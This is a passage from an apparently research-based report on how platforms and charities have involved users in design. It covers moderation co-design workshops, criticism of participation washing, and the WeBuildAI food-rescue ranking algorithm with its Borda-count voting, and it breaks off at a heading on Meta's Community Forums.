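Individual settings can settle many conflicts over an interface, such as text size, because each person can choose their own. Quoting is different because it involves two people, and when they disagree, only one can get their way. Mastodon gave the final say to the person quoted, whether that person is a teenager facing a pile-on or a government agency facing criticism. This may be the right choice, since the teenager has more to lose, but it favours one side, and calling it user control hides that.

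A better consultation would have put the conflict to participants directly. Mastodon could have shown the FBI example and a pile-on to people who quote, people who have been harassed and people in both groups, and asked what should happen in each case. It could then have published what each group wanted, where its members disagreed, and which requests it turned down and why, all without naming participants. A vote would have been simpler, but Black users would probably have been a small minority of the voters.

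Mastodon came closer to this in 2026, when it published anonymous answers and the make-up of the group, so outsiders know who was missing. It will need those missing people for its work on reply controls, where the same conflict is likely to return. Several respondents wanted authors to be able to remove replies from their threads. That would have helped the woman in Okereke's story, but it would also let an author remove a correction.

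## Research workshops with users whose posts or accounts platforms removed

Mastodon never explained how it chose the community leaders it consulted or what it asked them. Academic researchers publish such details about their co-design workshops, so their studies give a clearer view of what happens in a session. Several of these studies deal with content moderation, or how platforms decide which posts and accounts to remove.

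Platform updates include changes to moderation rules, which can drive people away. Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, give the example of Tumblr, a blogging site where trans users had built a community partly around erotic content. After Tumblr changed its policy in 2018, its software flagged posts aggressively and more than 20% of its users left.

### How a workshop runs

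Vaccaro and colleagues wanted to know how users could challenge moderation decisions, and shape the rules behind them, within the platform itself. Facebook's software had earlier suspended Native Americans with surnames such as Lone Hill and Brown Eyes under the company's "real name" policy. Some got their accounts corrected by appealing, but Facebook changed its process only after the community went outside the platform, to the press.

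The researchers recruited people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists through newsletters, community organisations and personal contacts. Platforms often remove artists' work for nudity even where the rules allow it, although artists are not marginalised in the same way as the other two groups. Of the 96 people who filled in a short survey, 33 belonged to none of the groups. Another 30 could not find a suitable date or did not turn up, which left 33 participants. Two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend.

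The researchers held nine workshops of two to six people, three for each group. Participants in each workshop shared one of the three identities, because people talk more freely about slurs or nudity with others in the same position. The researchers varied age, income and other characteristics so that participants would still have differences to discuss. They paid each person about $50, at $20 an hour for a two-hour session and half an hour of preparation. These payments totalled about $1,650, which a large platform could easily afford, though the researchers' time would have cost far more.

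The participants worked through five tasks:

1. At home, they filled in a workbook about their use of social media and read three true stories. In one, Facebook took 20 minutes to delete a mother's post about a man who had shouted racist abuse at her young sons. The others were about a gender-fluid sex worker on Tumblr and a painter whom Instagram had suspended.
2. In the workshop, they wrote a school report for the platform in one of the stories. They chose the subjects, such as fairness or honesty, and gave a grade for each.
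3. They listed the advantages and drawbacks of four ways to contest a decision: the usual "request review" button, a detailed form, a community forum, and a professional who argues the user's case.
4. They designed a magical mug that could help the person in the story. The magic was there to stop them from thinking only of what platforms already offer.
5. They designed any system they liked to help a community influence moderation, on the assumption that the platform would support it.

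The prototypes were sketches and written descriptions. Two researchers separately grouped the words from the school reports, then compared groupings until they agreed. They also looked for recurring ideas in the designs and conversations, and sorted the 18 most common into three themes. Participants discussed common themes at the end of each session, but the researchers made the final selection.

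The COVID-19 pandemic forced the workshops online, which caused difficulties that a platform would also face. A few people could not learn the whiteboard software in time, and others had such poor connections that they could join only by audio. Participants also interrupted each other less and tended to present all their ideas at once. But the online format let one participant walk the group around their home and show the artwork they had tried to post before losing their account.

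### What the participants designed

In the school reports, 20 of the 33 participants graded the platform on inclusiveness or a related value, 19 on competence and 14 on communication. The three themes in the designs were representation, communication and compassion.

On representation, one participant proposed showing disputed posts to a random jury of perhaps 1,000 users. Another wanted an elected board to set standards and hear disputes. They thought members of a community would understand posts that outsiders misread. The workshops took place during the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020, and one participant pointed out that most people would have known nothing about George Floyd if platforms had censored violent videos.

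The participants saw problems with these ideas too. A majority could vote against a minority, people with extreme views might be the keenest to volunteer, and jurors would have to look at disturbing material. They also disagreed about who could represent whom. Some thought only people with personal experience of an issue should judge a post about it. One Black man in his late 40s said he could not speak for women of colour, or even for a Black man of 22, so a single seat for "the Black community" would not meet his objection.

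The ideas about communication included help with wording an appeal, specific reasons for a removal and a conversation with a human moderator. One participant designed a mug for users' worries, which would evaporate and then fill the mugs of Instagram's leaders at their next board meeting. This participant expected Instagram to dismiss complaints from a small group because it had 100 million other users, and thought only large numbers could force it to act.

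Compassion was the most common theme, which surprised the researchers. Participants wanted moderators to acknowledge the harm a wrong decision does, and they wanted platforms to direct people to counselling or put them in touch with friends. For example, only two friends had replied with support before Facebook deleted the mother's post about racist abuse.

The exercises probably influenced these results. The mug instructions encouraged participants to build on the idea that a form can help someone know what to say, and help with wording an appeal then became part of a main theme. A mug for one distressed person is also likely to prompt ideas about comfort. Participants may well have wanted both comfort and help with wording anyway, but the study cannot show how often they would have raised these unprompted. The groups were also small and self-selected. Two of the three LGBTQ+ workshops had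 only white participants, and nobody in any of the nine workshops described themselves as non-binary.

### Carolina Are's workshops on malicious reporting

Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University who had lost social media accounts herself, ran a series of workshops on malicious reporting between January and May 2023. In malicious reporting, people misuse a platform's reporting tool to silence an account, often by organising many others to report it too. The 45 participants came from Europe, the Americas, Asia and Africa, and women were over-represented.

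According to Superbloom, the design organisation that helped run the series, the workshops had three groups of participants. The first was LGBTQ+ people who had experienced censorship or mass reporting. The second was adult-content creators, including photographers, pole dancers and sex workers, many of whom depend on social media for their income. The third was activists and journalists who post about human rights cases and lose material that platforms classify as violent or sensitive.

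Participants received information and scenarios in advance, then worked in small groups on ways to protect users who think they are losing posts or accounts because of mass reports, and ways to help people after a deletion. The scenarios used characters drawn in the style of tarot cards, with stories of account deletion from Are's earlier research. Characters like these let people discuss a painful loss without having to describe their own.

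Their main proposals were these:

- Platforms should give detailed information about moderation, so that users can defend themselves.
- Users should be able to register as members of a protected group, which would speed up their appeals and bring help during an attack.
- Users should have finer control over what they see, with regular reminders that they can change their choices.

Fast appeals matter to someone who loses income every day an account is down. But the register would give the platform a list of LGBTQ+ people and sex workers, which could put them in danger if it leaked or a hostile government demanded it. Harassers could also register falsely. A safer version might give priority to any account that suddenly receives many reports, whoever owns it.

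Participants also wanted the law to give platforms a duty of care towards users. Northumbria University's *New report tackles malicious flagging and de-platforming across social media platforms* (2023) lists compensation for wrongful censorship and workers' rights among their other demands. These demands go well beyond the design of an appeal form. For people who earn a living on a platform, losing an account can be much like losing a job, but without an employee's protections.

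Superbloom asked participants what already made them feel more secure. They named contact with similar creators, knowledge of the rules, and having a friend who worked at the platform. The last depends on luck. Some people recover an account because they know Are, who does unpaid work putting banned users in touch with companies, while others with an equally good case do not recover theirs.

All the participants wanted a clear place in decisions about reporting and account removal. Superbloom concludes by calling only for "more consultation". Are, Collingham and colleagues (2024) address the recommendations in *Co-designing Platform Governance Policies* to the companies, whose staff can use the report for free.

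### Where LGBTQ+ users' values clash with those of platforms

Michael Ann DeVito, who led the study of the #RIPTwitter protest, later worked with LGBTQ+ users on what they wanted from platforms in general. For *Values (Mis)alignment*, DeVito, Walker and Fernandez (2021) held five discussions over 11 days in a secret Facebook group. Participants could answer when they had time, and did not have to travel or come out publicly.

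The researchers advertised on Facebook to reach people outside their own circles, and 815 people expressed interest. They invited 77, chosen to vary in age, race, gender identity, sexual orientation and the kind of place they lived, and 47 accepted. Participants received $50 for four of the five activities, and another $25 if they completed all five and commented on other people's answers. Even so, a third dropped out, some for lack of time, leaving 31 who finished. A platform that invites only as many people as it needs may therefore end up with too few, and the busiest people are likely to be missing.

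All the participants valued online LGBTQ+ spaces or worried about them, and they often expected anything a platform did to make things worse. People who expect this may resist an update before they know what it does. DeVito and colleagues attribute the worry to a clash of values. Participants thought platforms wanted posts to spread widely and attract as many reactions as possible, while they themselves wanted privacy, support and control.

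One participant was afraid that Tumblr's ranking algorithm would spread a personal post because friends had reacted to it with sympathy. The algorithm could treat their replies as a sign of popularity, when the participant wanted only those friends to see the post. Another participant described how a community site for people interested in BDSM began to let members search profiles by age, sex, orientation and location. Nobody could opt out of the search, unwanted sexual messages increased, and many people left.

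DeVito and colleagues summarise what participants wanted as two values, self-determination and inclusion. Self-determination is the ability of people and groups to decide which rules, technical systems and other people will affect them. Inclusion is a group's ability to welcome its whole community while keeping members safe. The researchers add that a group's local context still matters when a platform introduces an upgrade.

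To support self-determination, participants suggested letting each group set its own word filters and ranking criteria. For example, a support group could rank questions above selfies. They wanted people to be able to opt out of features and to appeal any automated decision to a human, preferably a fellow member. To promote inclusion, half of the participants suggested electing moderators regularly, since on many platforms a group's founder can stay in charge indefinitely. One participant noticed that moderators were often white and that trans men of colour were under-represented.

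The two values can conflict. Some groups automatically delete the word "queer" because it hurts members who know it as a slur, but this can shut out people who use it to describe themselves. Local control would let each group decide whether to delete the word, but it wouldn't settle disagreements among members.

Users attribute these values to platforms, and the companies might describe their aims differently. The participants all lived in the United States, and holding the study on Facebook may have limited what they imagined. DeVito and colleagues did ask them to design an ideal space from scratch, but most preferred to repair the platforms where they had already built friendships and groups, so the researchers changed the remaining activities. Imaginative exercises are still useful, as Arnstein's example of the playgrounds suggests, but organisers have to notice when participants already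 know what they want.

### Activists who need both safety and an audience

For *Social Media for Activists*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 activists in Germany, nine from an environmental movement and five from a queer-feminist one. They were 19 to 27 years old and received €30 each. The researchers gave each person a card-sorting task instead of running group design exercises. The activists placed their everyday tasks on a chart by how much each task achieved and whether they used technology for it, then explained what could be better. They also described their ideal platform.

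The activists' main need was safety. Ten of the 14 had received abuse online, including death threats in at least one case, and all five queer-feminists had experienced or witnessed assaults in person. Several avoided posting anything that would identify them. Yet all 14 needed to reach an audience, and one complained that Instagram had shown a post to only a third of their group's followers. Instagram's move to video in 2022 had put some activists in the same position.

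The activists disagreed about some of the remedies. Many wanted more anonymity, while three wanted every account tied to a real person so that harassers could not keep returning under new names. One of the three also asked for more levels of anonymity. A platform could satisfy that person by keeping names on file and hiding them from other users, but this would not protect an activist from a leak or a hostile state. Five people wanted to understand the ranking algorithm and help shape it, and four wanted posts in chronological order with no algorithm.

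The queer-feminist group collects and publishes reports of street harassment, but existing hate-speech filters remove some of them because the reports quote the harassers. A company could measure that its new filter catches, say, 95% of abusive comments and still miss this problem. A few members of the group would probably find it within minutes if they tried the filter on their own messages before its release.

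While the interviews were going on, Instagram announced a plan to reduce political content. Three activists objected to it, but they could only react to a decision the company had already made.

### What a platform could do before an update

None of these four studies was about platform updates in general. Their proposals for moderation and ranking can still be sorted by what a company could do before it changes either one:

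| Step before the update | What participants asked for | Studies that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Juries, elected boards or moderators, or a share in decisions about rules and ranking | All four |
| Advance notice | Clear rules, and a description of what the software will do, before people join a group | DeVito and colleagues only, and not specifically about updates |
| Explanation | Specific reasons for a removal, or an account of how ranking works | All four |
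| Trial with an exit | Ways to opt out, choose what to see or return to posts in order of time | All four for the exit; the trial is an inference |
| Appeal | A human who can reverse a decision, with faster help for people under attack | Vaccaro and colleagues, Are, DeVito and colleagues |

Agreement among the four studies carries some weight because the researchers used different methods and recruited in different places. However, each study involved a small group of volunteers that included LGBTQ+ people or feminists. The case for advance notice depends more on what happened at Instagram and Wikipedia than on these studies.

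A platform planning a stricter nudity filter could pay dancers, painters and trans users to run a prototype on their old posts and mark its mistakes. Their representatives could help set the error rate above which the company would not release the filter. The company could then announce the filter a month ahead, with examples of what it removes, and let volunteers try it and switch back if they wish. Human reviewers who know these communities would need to be in place on the first day, when unexpected errors are most likely. A good appeals process matters more here than for a ranking change, because a platform cannot let people opt out of a rule that protects others.

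Choosing who represents users is the hardest step to design. *Platform://Democracy* (Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, 2023) discusses a commission staffed by experts from organisations that work on platform governance. Such experts would understand the rules and, unlike most users, have time to read long documents. But an expert on moderation may never have lost an account, and many participants in Vaccaro and colleagues' workshops wanted representatives who knew their community from the inside.

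All four projects ended with recommendations that the researchers had no power to implement. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention that platforms had recently introduced some measures in a similar spirit, including Birdwatch, Twitter's system for letting users add notes to misleading tweets. Twitter launched Birdwatch before their paper came out, so the paper cannot have prompted it. Later workshops by Hwang, Rollins and colleagues (2025), on how online communities could govern themselves and share tools, also left how to build those tools to future work. Studies that stop at this stage can show what people want, but not whether getting it would make them resist an update less.

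### Extractive and cosmetic participation

Some researchers doubt that workshops like these help participants much. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) summarises Sloane and colleagues' criticism of "participation washing", in which designers benefit at participants' expense and use their involvement to make it look as though they agreed to an undemocratic decision. *Information Access of the Oppressed* (Mitra, Neophytou and Gururaja, 2026) cites a warning from Birhane and colleagues that organisers can take over a community's knowledge and labour for their own purposes.

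Lack of pay is the easiest part of this to fix. The Oakland activists who helped Nextdoor for free came to feel exploited, whereas Vaccaro, DeVito and Luther and their colleagues all paid their participants. But the rates suggest that some people's time is valued more than others'. Kim and colleagues gave AI researchers $50 for a one-hour interview, about what Vaccaro and colleagues' participants had earned for two and a half hours five years earlier. Paying participants also doesn't give them control over the result.

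Mitra and colleagues see control as the main problem. They argue that even in participatory design, technologists usually decide what participants may discuss and can block any proposal. They want designers to deliberately leave platforms unfinished so that communities can keep changing them. They follow the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire, who held that oppressed people must take part in their own liberation and cannot be given it by others.

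An unfinished platform would give communities far more power than a workshop does, but also more work. Eleven of the 14 German activists already lacked time for their activism. Some of Vaccaro and colleagues' participants thought the work involved could make moderation by users fail, and one expected that making everybody take part would "crash" the platform. Mitra and colleagues quote an older objection that most users care more about their own work than about building tools. The few members with time and technical skill might therefore end up controlling the platform, unless somebody pays and trains the others.

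According to Kim and colleagues, other researchers have responded to the criticism by trying to improve participation. They have studied current practice, written guidance, and developed ways to judge how much power a project gives its participants. Kim and colleagues interviewed five AI researchers and concluded that the results depend heavily on the relationship between researchers and participants. They recommend building that relationship carefully and recording how researchers recruited participants. Their evidence comes only from researchers, and they accept that a fuller study would have to include community groups.

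The criticism of participation washing applies only partly to the moderation workshops. The researchers chose the topics, set the tasks and interpreted the answers, so participants had limited control over the studies. But no platform was using the sessions to justify a decision it had already made. The greater risk was that participants would describe painful experiences and nothing would change as a result. If a company ran the same workshop a week before a release, participants would have good reason to suspect that it wanted their endorsement more than their advice. The company could address that suspicion by stating in advance which decisions were still open.

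### How often participants get real power

Two recent surveys cover participation in AI projects, a category that includes ranking algorithms but also systems for health care, conservation and public services. One, by Kim and colleagues, examined 37 projects. Researchers usually recruited the participants themselves, often through organisations, social media or events. They mostly recruited people who would use the system to make decisions, or people who produced and labelled its data. People affected by those decisions could be left out. One health-care project, for instance, involved medical staff but not patients. A platform would do the same if it consulted the moderators who operate a filter but not the users whose posts it removes.

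Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 projects. Participants most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and community-led projects and co-design were common. Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions and left out those that merely tested a system on users, so the catalogue can't show how common such influence is. He searched mainly in English and German, and relied on public documents that often lacked independent confirmation.

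Neither collection can therefore show what share of all AI projects give participants real power. Kim and colleagues looked for variety and stopped when they found no new kinds of recruitment, so their 37 projects are not a representative sample either. They cite interviews in which 70% of AI practitioners said the group of people they had involved was not inclusive enough.

In both collections, participation was less common in building the model than at other stages. Much can change at that stage, because engineers have to turn a general wish such as "fairness" into exact rules about who gets what. Participation is possible there, as in WeBuildAI, where people affected by a food charity's decisions helped build a working algorithm.

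## WeBuildAI: a ranking rule built from the judgments of those it affects

The moderation workshops produced ideas that somebody else would have to turn into software, whereas in *WeBuildAI* participants' own judgments became the ranking rule. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built the rule with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's problem resembles Instagram's because it has to rank hundreds of possible recipients for each donation, and an organisation that always ranks low gets nothing.

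### Who took part

When a donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher picks a recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and tended to choose organisations that came to mind easily. As a result, 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations, although nobody had planned this.

The charity wanted software that would save dispatchers time and spread the food more fairly. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so always choosing the nearest recipient would shorten volunteers' drives but send more food to better-off neighbourhoods. Staff were unsure how to balance need against distance, so they were willing to let others help decide.

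The researchers worked with 23 participants over a year: the three employees who oversaw donations, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. All but the employees had replied to an email from the charity. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour, half the rate in Vaccaro and colleagues' moderation workshops. Fifteen completed every individual session. The other eight dropped out early because their jobs or schedules changed.

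The people who eat the food did not take part in the project. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely knew how the charity worked and that the charity had no contact details for them, so employees of the recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white, and most of those who answered a survey had a university degree. The researchers planned to recruit clients and minority groups later. The study is therefore a better test of the method than of how to involve a marginalised community.

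### From choices between pairs to a formula

The researchers began with the features that the ranking could use. In 2017, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had studied how people connected with the charity thought it should allocate food. From their answers, the WeBuildAI team kept eight features that came up often and had reliable data:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
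- the number of clients the organisation serves
- access to fresh food, average income and the poverty rate in the clients' neighbourhood
- the time since the organisation's last donation, and its total over three months
- whether the food is a common type, such as bread, or a less common one, such as meat

They left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at clients' race, age or gender. They also lost information about how quickly an organisation could hand out the food, which people had considered important.

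Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose who should get the donation. From these choices, software estimated how much each feature mattered to that person. The model assumes that a person's judgment of a recipient x is roughly a weighted sum of its features:

u(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Each x is a feature, such as travel time, and each β is the weight this person gives it. The sum represents how much good the person thinks the donation would do, which need not be the same as what suits them. Because people are not perfectly consistent, the model adds a random error with a normal distribution to each judgment. If both errors have standard deviation σ, the probability that the person chooses x over y is

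P(x over y) = Φ((u(x) − u(y)) ÷ (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software adjusts the weights until the predicted choices fit the real ones as well as possible.

Suppose a volunteer's weights are −0.04 for each minute of driving and +0.05 for each percentage point of poverty. A shelter 10 minutes away in an area with 15% poverty scores −0.4 + 0.75 = 0.35. A pantry 25 minutes away in an area with 45% poverty scores −1.0 + 2.25 = 1.25. With σ = 1, the model gives a probability of about 74% that this volunteer sends the food to the pantry.

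A weighted sum cannot represent every opinion. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, but the formula can only steadily raise or steadily lower an organisation's score as its size increases. The researchers tried more flexible models, but these predicted people's choices less accurately because there were too few answers to fit the models.

### Letting people check the formula

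In the next session, participants could write a rule of their own by giving points to each feature. Many found that this clarified their thinking. One volunteer, who had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, decided while writing the rule that size should not matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their formula.

Finally, the researchers tested both rules on 50 new pairs. Among the 14 people with complete results, the fitted formula predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rule 78%. Participants saw the two rules as graphs, without being told which was which, and went through the pairs where the rules gave the wrong answer or disagreed. Ten of the 15 participants chose the fitted formula and five chose their handwritten rule.

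The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers and the formula predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his case-by-case choices. Social media ranking algorithms learn from what users click on, and users who consider those clicks a bad habit usually cannot substitute a rule of their own.

The way the researchers asked also affected the answers. Comparing pairs made one employee think of the daily work of finding drivers, and her formula emphasised travel time. When she wrote a rule, she emphasised income and poverty. She chose the formula because she found it more practical. Random errors in people's formulas should partly cancel out when many people vote, but if the questions push everyone in the same direction, adding participants will not correct the error.

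### Combining the rankings by Borda count

For each new donation, every participant's chosen rule ranks all the available recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda count, a voting method that gives points for each position. With m options, the option in position k gets m − k points, so with four options the points are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Here is an example with three people and four recipients:

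| Ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B, A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C, B, A, D | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A, B and C each have one first place, so counting only first choices would give a tie. B wins the Borda count because nobody ranks it lower than second.

Unequal weights can change the winner. If the first person's vote counts three times, A gets 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 points, B gets 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 and C gets 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, so A wins.

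412 Food Rescue's participants set such weights themselves. All but one thought that a group's vote should depend on its role, and the researchers used the average of their proposals:

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

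Thirteen of the 15 people who proposed weights gave the most weight to staff, because staff run the whole operation and know it best. Nearly everyone, including the donors, gave donors the least weight or tied them for the least, because donors' involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

In the three-person example, A beats B only if the people who prefer A hold more than half the weight. If the staff preferred recipient A to recipient B and all the other groups preferred B, B would win by 54 to 46. But the staff would need only one other group to agree with them for A to win. Each employee's rule also counted about five times as much as that of someone from a recipient organisation. The participants agreed to this, though people whose organisations depend on the charity for food may have been reluctant to suggest giving it less power.

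The system recommends the top twelve organisations to a dispatcher, who sees their Borda scores and how each group ranked them, then makes the final choice. Most participants wanted a person to decide, because dispatchers know things that are not in the data. One employee gave the example of an organisation that loves peaches because it bakes pies.

### When participants disagree more

Participants' views overlapped a good deal. They all favoured poorer areas, and every group ranked distance among its top three factors. The main difference was that staff cared most about travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups gave most features similar weight.

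Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, reanalysed the answers of 19 participants and found that the choice of voting method made little difference. They compared the Borda count with four alternatives by counting how many pairs of recipients each joint ranking put in the order a participant wanted. Under every method, the ranking matched the least satisfied participant's preferences on about 58% of pairs. That is little better than the 50% expected from a random ranking, so some participants still had little influence.

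To see what happens when people disagree more, the researchers kept only two features, the time since the last donation and the total received. The Borda count's ranking then agreed with the person it served worst on about 9% of pairs. A method called Proportional Sequential Borda raised this to 30%. It fills the ranking one place at a time and, after each choice, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to it, giving others more say over the next place.

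Suppose that 60% of voters rank four options A, B, C, D and 40% rank them D, C, B, A. The Borda count gives A 180 points, B 160, C 140 and D 120. This is the majority's order, so it disagrees with the minority on all six pairs of options. The proportional method guarantees a ranking that agrees with the minority on at least two of the six. On a platform like Mastodon, where marginalised users wanted opposite things from quote posts, the choice of method could matter more than how carefully anyone fitted the individual formulas.

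### Comparison with past allocations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 real donations from March to August 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
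| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, 0 = equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. Choosing recipients at random spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, so a more equal spread does not require anyone's participation. The results for poverty and distance are more impressive because the algorithm improved both at once.

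None of this proves that participation made the algorithm better, because the researchers did not compare it with one that engineers had designed alone for the same purpose. The engineers' algorithm might have done equally well, since any rule that favours short drives, poverty and a long wait since the last donation would probably beat a hurried dispatcher. The simulation also assumed that organisations would accept whatever the algorithm sent them, as long as they were open and took that type of food.

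### What participants said about fairness and trust

In interviews, all participants said the charity's openness and its inclusion of several groups made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer and more trustworthy. Eight came to view the charity more favourably or sympathise with it more, some because they had learned how hard the choices were. Four said they felt more motivated to work with it.

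One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but many volunteers' rules gave need as much weight as distance. She concluded that she had been hearing mostly from the people who complained. Staff also found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations.

Seeing other people's rules did not always increase trust. A volunteer in her twenties noticed that staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it, but she trusted the charity less. She also wondered whether others had put as much effort into their rules as she had. A survey that measured only procedural fairness or only trust in the organisation would not have shown this difference.

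The favourable answers warrant caution because the people who gave them had volunteered, stayed for a year and were talking to the researchers who had built the system. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a good reason for him, but it doesn't apply to people who have never met them.

### What the charity put to use

When Lee and colleagues published their results, they had not yet used the algorithm for real donations but planned to do so next. The charity's dispatchers now have a related tool called Suggested Nonprofits, a ranked list of recipients that grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that 412 Food Rescue and similar charities use, introduced the tool in July 2024 in *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*.

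The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. The description does not mention participants' formulas, a vote or a Borda count. The tool also does not use figures on food insecurity, because these are missing for some of the areas where the platform operates. 412 Food Rescue's staff had weighted distance and time since the last donation most heavily, while the volunteer who lost trust in the charity had cared most about measures of need, so the published tool is closer to the staff's priorities than to hers.

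The ranking rule seems to help smaller organisations. A dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue said it helped staff spread donations to newer and underserved ones. Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, reports that the quarter of sites that had received the fewest donations have since doubled the number they receive. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no comparison group, and some sites that had an unusually quiet period would have recovered anyway. A site can also double its number by going from one donation to two.

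The participants' work may therefore have influenced the tool's general design, but there is no public evidence that their votes decide where food goes. It is doubtful that the instrumental voice they had over the study's prototype extended to the charity's actual decisions.

### How far this measures resistance

WeBuildAI measured attitudes. The researchers never released the algorithm, so nobody had a chance to resist it. Four people said they were more motivated, which is encouraging, but this is a statement of intent, and the study had no comparison group.

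Lee and colleagues cite Boston as an example of resistance, where the city dropped software for scheduling school start times after the community objected, even though its developers had tried to reduce racial disparities. The researchers blame a failure to consider what mattered to the people affected. That would explain the objections, but one case is not enough to show that involving those people would have prevented them.

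A food charity would be a good place to test whether hearing that others helped to build an algorithm affects people who were not involved, because volunteers can decline a long drive, recipient organisations can turn down food and dispatchers can overrule the list. The charity could release the same algorithm to everyone, tell a random half of the volunteers how people like them had helped to build it, and compare how many rescues each half accepts.

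### What a feed with millions of users would need

A shared rule suits some parts of a feed better than others. At the charity, everyone ranked the same recipients and considered what would do the most good. People want different things from a feed, so the platform would still have to predict what each user likes. Participants could vote on how posts compete for attention, such as how much of an advantage video gets or whether reshared posts rank below original ones, both of which Instagram decided alone.

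Participants would also need features they can understand. Lee and colleagues used eight features and say that a system with hundreds would need new ways to explain and combine them. "Posted by an account you follow" and "likely to attract abuse" are both easy to understand, but the second depends on another model's prediction, which may be less accurate for some communities than for others.

Speed is a more technical obstacle, as WeBuildAI took about five seconds per donation. If 1,000 participants' formulas each had to score 1,000 posts, the platform would calculate a million scores every time somebody opened the app. It could save time by merging the formulas into one beforehand, but a simple average of the weights favours the majority, as the Borda count does. Baharav and colleagues propose an "angular mean", which treats each person's weights as a direction and finds the direction with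 the smallest average squared angle to all of them. They prove that, if the items' features are distributed symmetrically enough, the merged formula will in the long run order at least 20% of pairs the way a group with 20% of the votes would, and likewise for any other share.

This promise does little for a small community. A group with 3% of the votes would be guaranteed its preferred order on only 3% of pairs, while a random ranking would match its preference on about 50%. The group would need more than its proportional share of votes, at least on the questions that affect it most. 412 Food Rescue's participants accepted unequal votes, but they gave the extra weight to the organisation in charge. A platform's users might do the same, or a majority might refuse to give a minority extra weight.

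People who post can also exploit a Borda count in a way that a food pantry can't. If three of five formulas rank post A above post B, A wins 3 points to 2. But if B's author then publishes a slightly worse copy, which every formula ranks just below the original, B gets 7 points and A gets 6. A platform would have to remove near-duplicates before counting.

A newer trial used a method that gives minorities a firmer guarantee. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a foundation invites about forty residents, chosen by lot, to distribute money to cultural projects each year. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how 38 residents divided 378,901 Swiss francs among 43 of 121 proposals in 2025. The residents agreed on eight goals, discussed the proposals in groups and then gave points individually. An algorithm turned these points and the groups' assessments into virtual money, and a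 project won if its supporters could pay for it together. Each decision came with a "voting receipt" that showed where the money had come from.

The basic method, called Equal Shares, gives every voter an equal share of the budget. If ten people have 1,000 francs each, three of them can fund a 3,000-franc project that the other seven dislike. In an ordinary vote, the seven could spend the whole 10,000 on their own favourites. A platform could apply this to a shared list, such as a page of trending posts, by giving each voter an equal share of the places. A group with 3% of the votes could then fill about three places in every hundred. Unlike WeBuildAI, the Winterthur algorithm was used to make real decisions, but a committee judging 121 proposals over several sessions is very different from a feed that changes every second.

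Larger systems of this kind are still mostly proposals. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that the Borda count could govern AI systems assembled from models that many people contribute. However, the researchers assembled and ran their systems centrally and did not test collective control.

Ekstrand and colleagues argue that users and creators should be full co-designers of recommender systems, helping to set the goals and to plan and interpret the tests. They also count the people a post is about as affected, even if those people never use the platform, like the homeless activist whom Nextdoor's members discussed. By this standard WeBuildAI was only partly co-designed, because participants set weights but the charity and the researchers chose the problem, the final list of features and the measures of success. In a similar project on a video app, full co-designers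 might ask whether watch time should count at all.

A single online community would be a more realistic place to start than a whole platform. Lee and colleagues think direct control by participants suits communities that already govern themselves, such as those on Reddit, and the LGBTQ+ participants in DeVito and colleagues' study wanted groups to set their own ranking criteria. If 30 members of a support group each spent five hours on the criteria at $20 an hour, paying them would cost $3,000. Most would know the other members, who could ask them directly why the feed had changed.

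## Meta's Community Forums and its January 2025 changes

Since 2022, Meta has invited thousands of randomly chosen people to discuss how its products should work, in events it calls Community Forums. In January 2025, it loosened its hate-speech rules, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and decided to recommend more political posts, without holding a forum on any of these changes.

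### How a deliberative poll works

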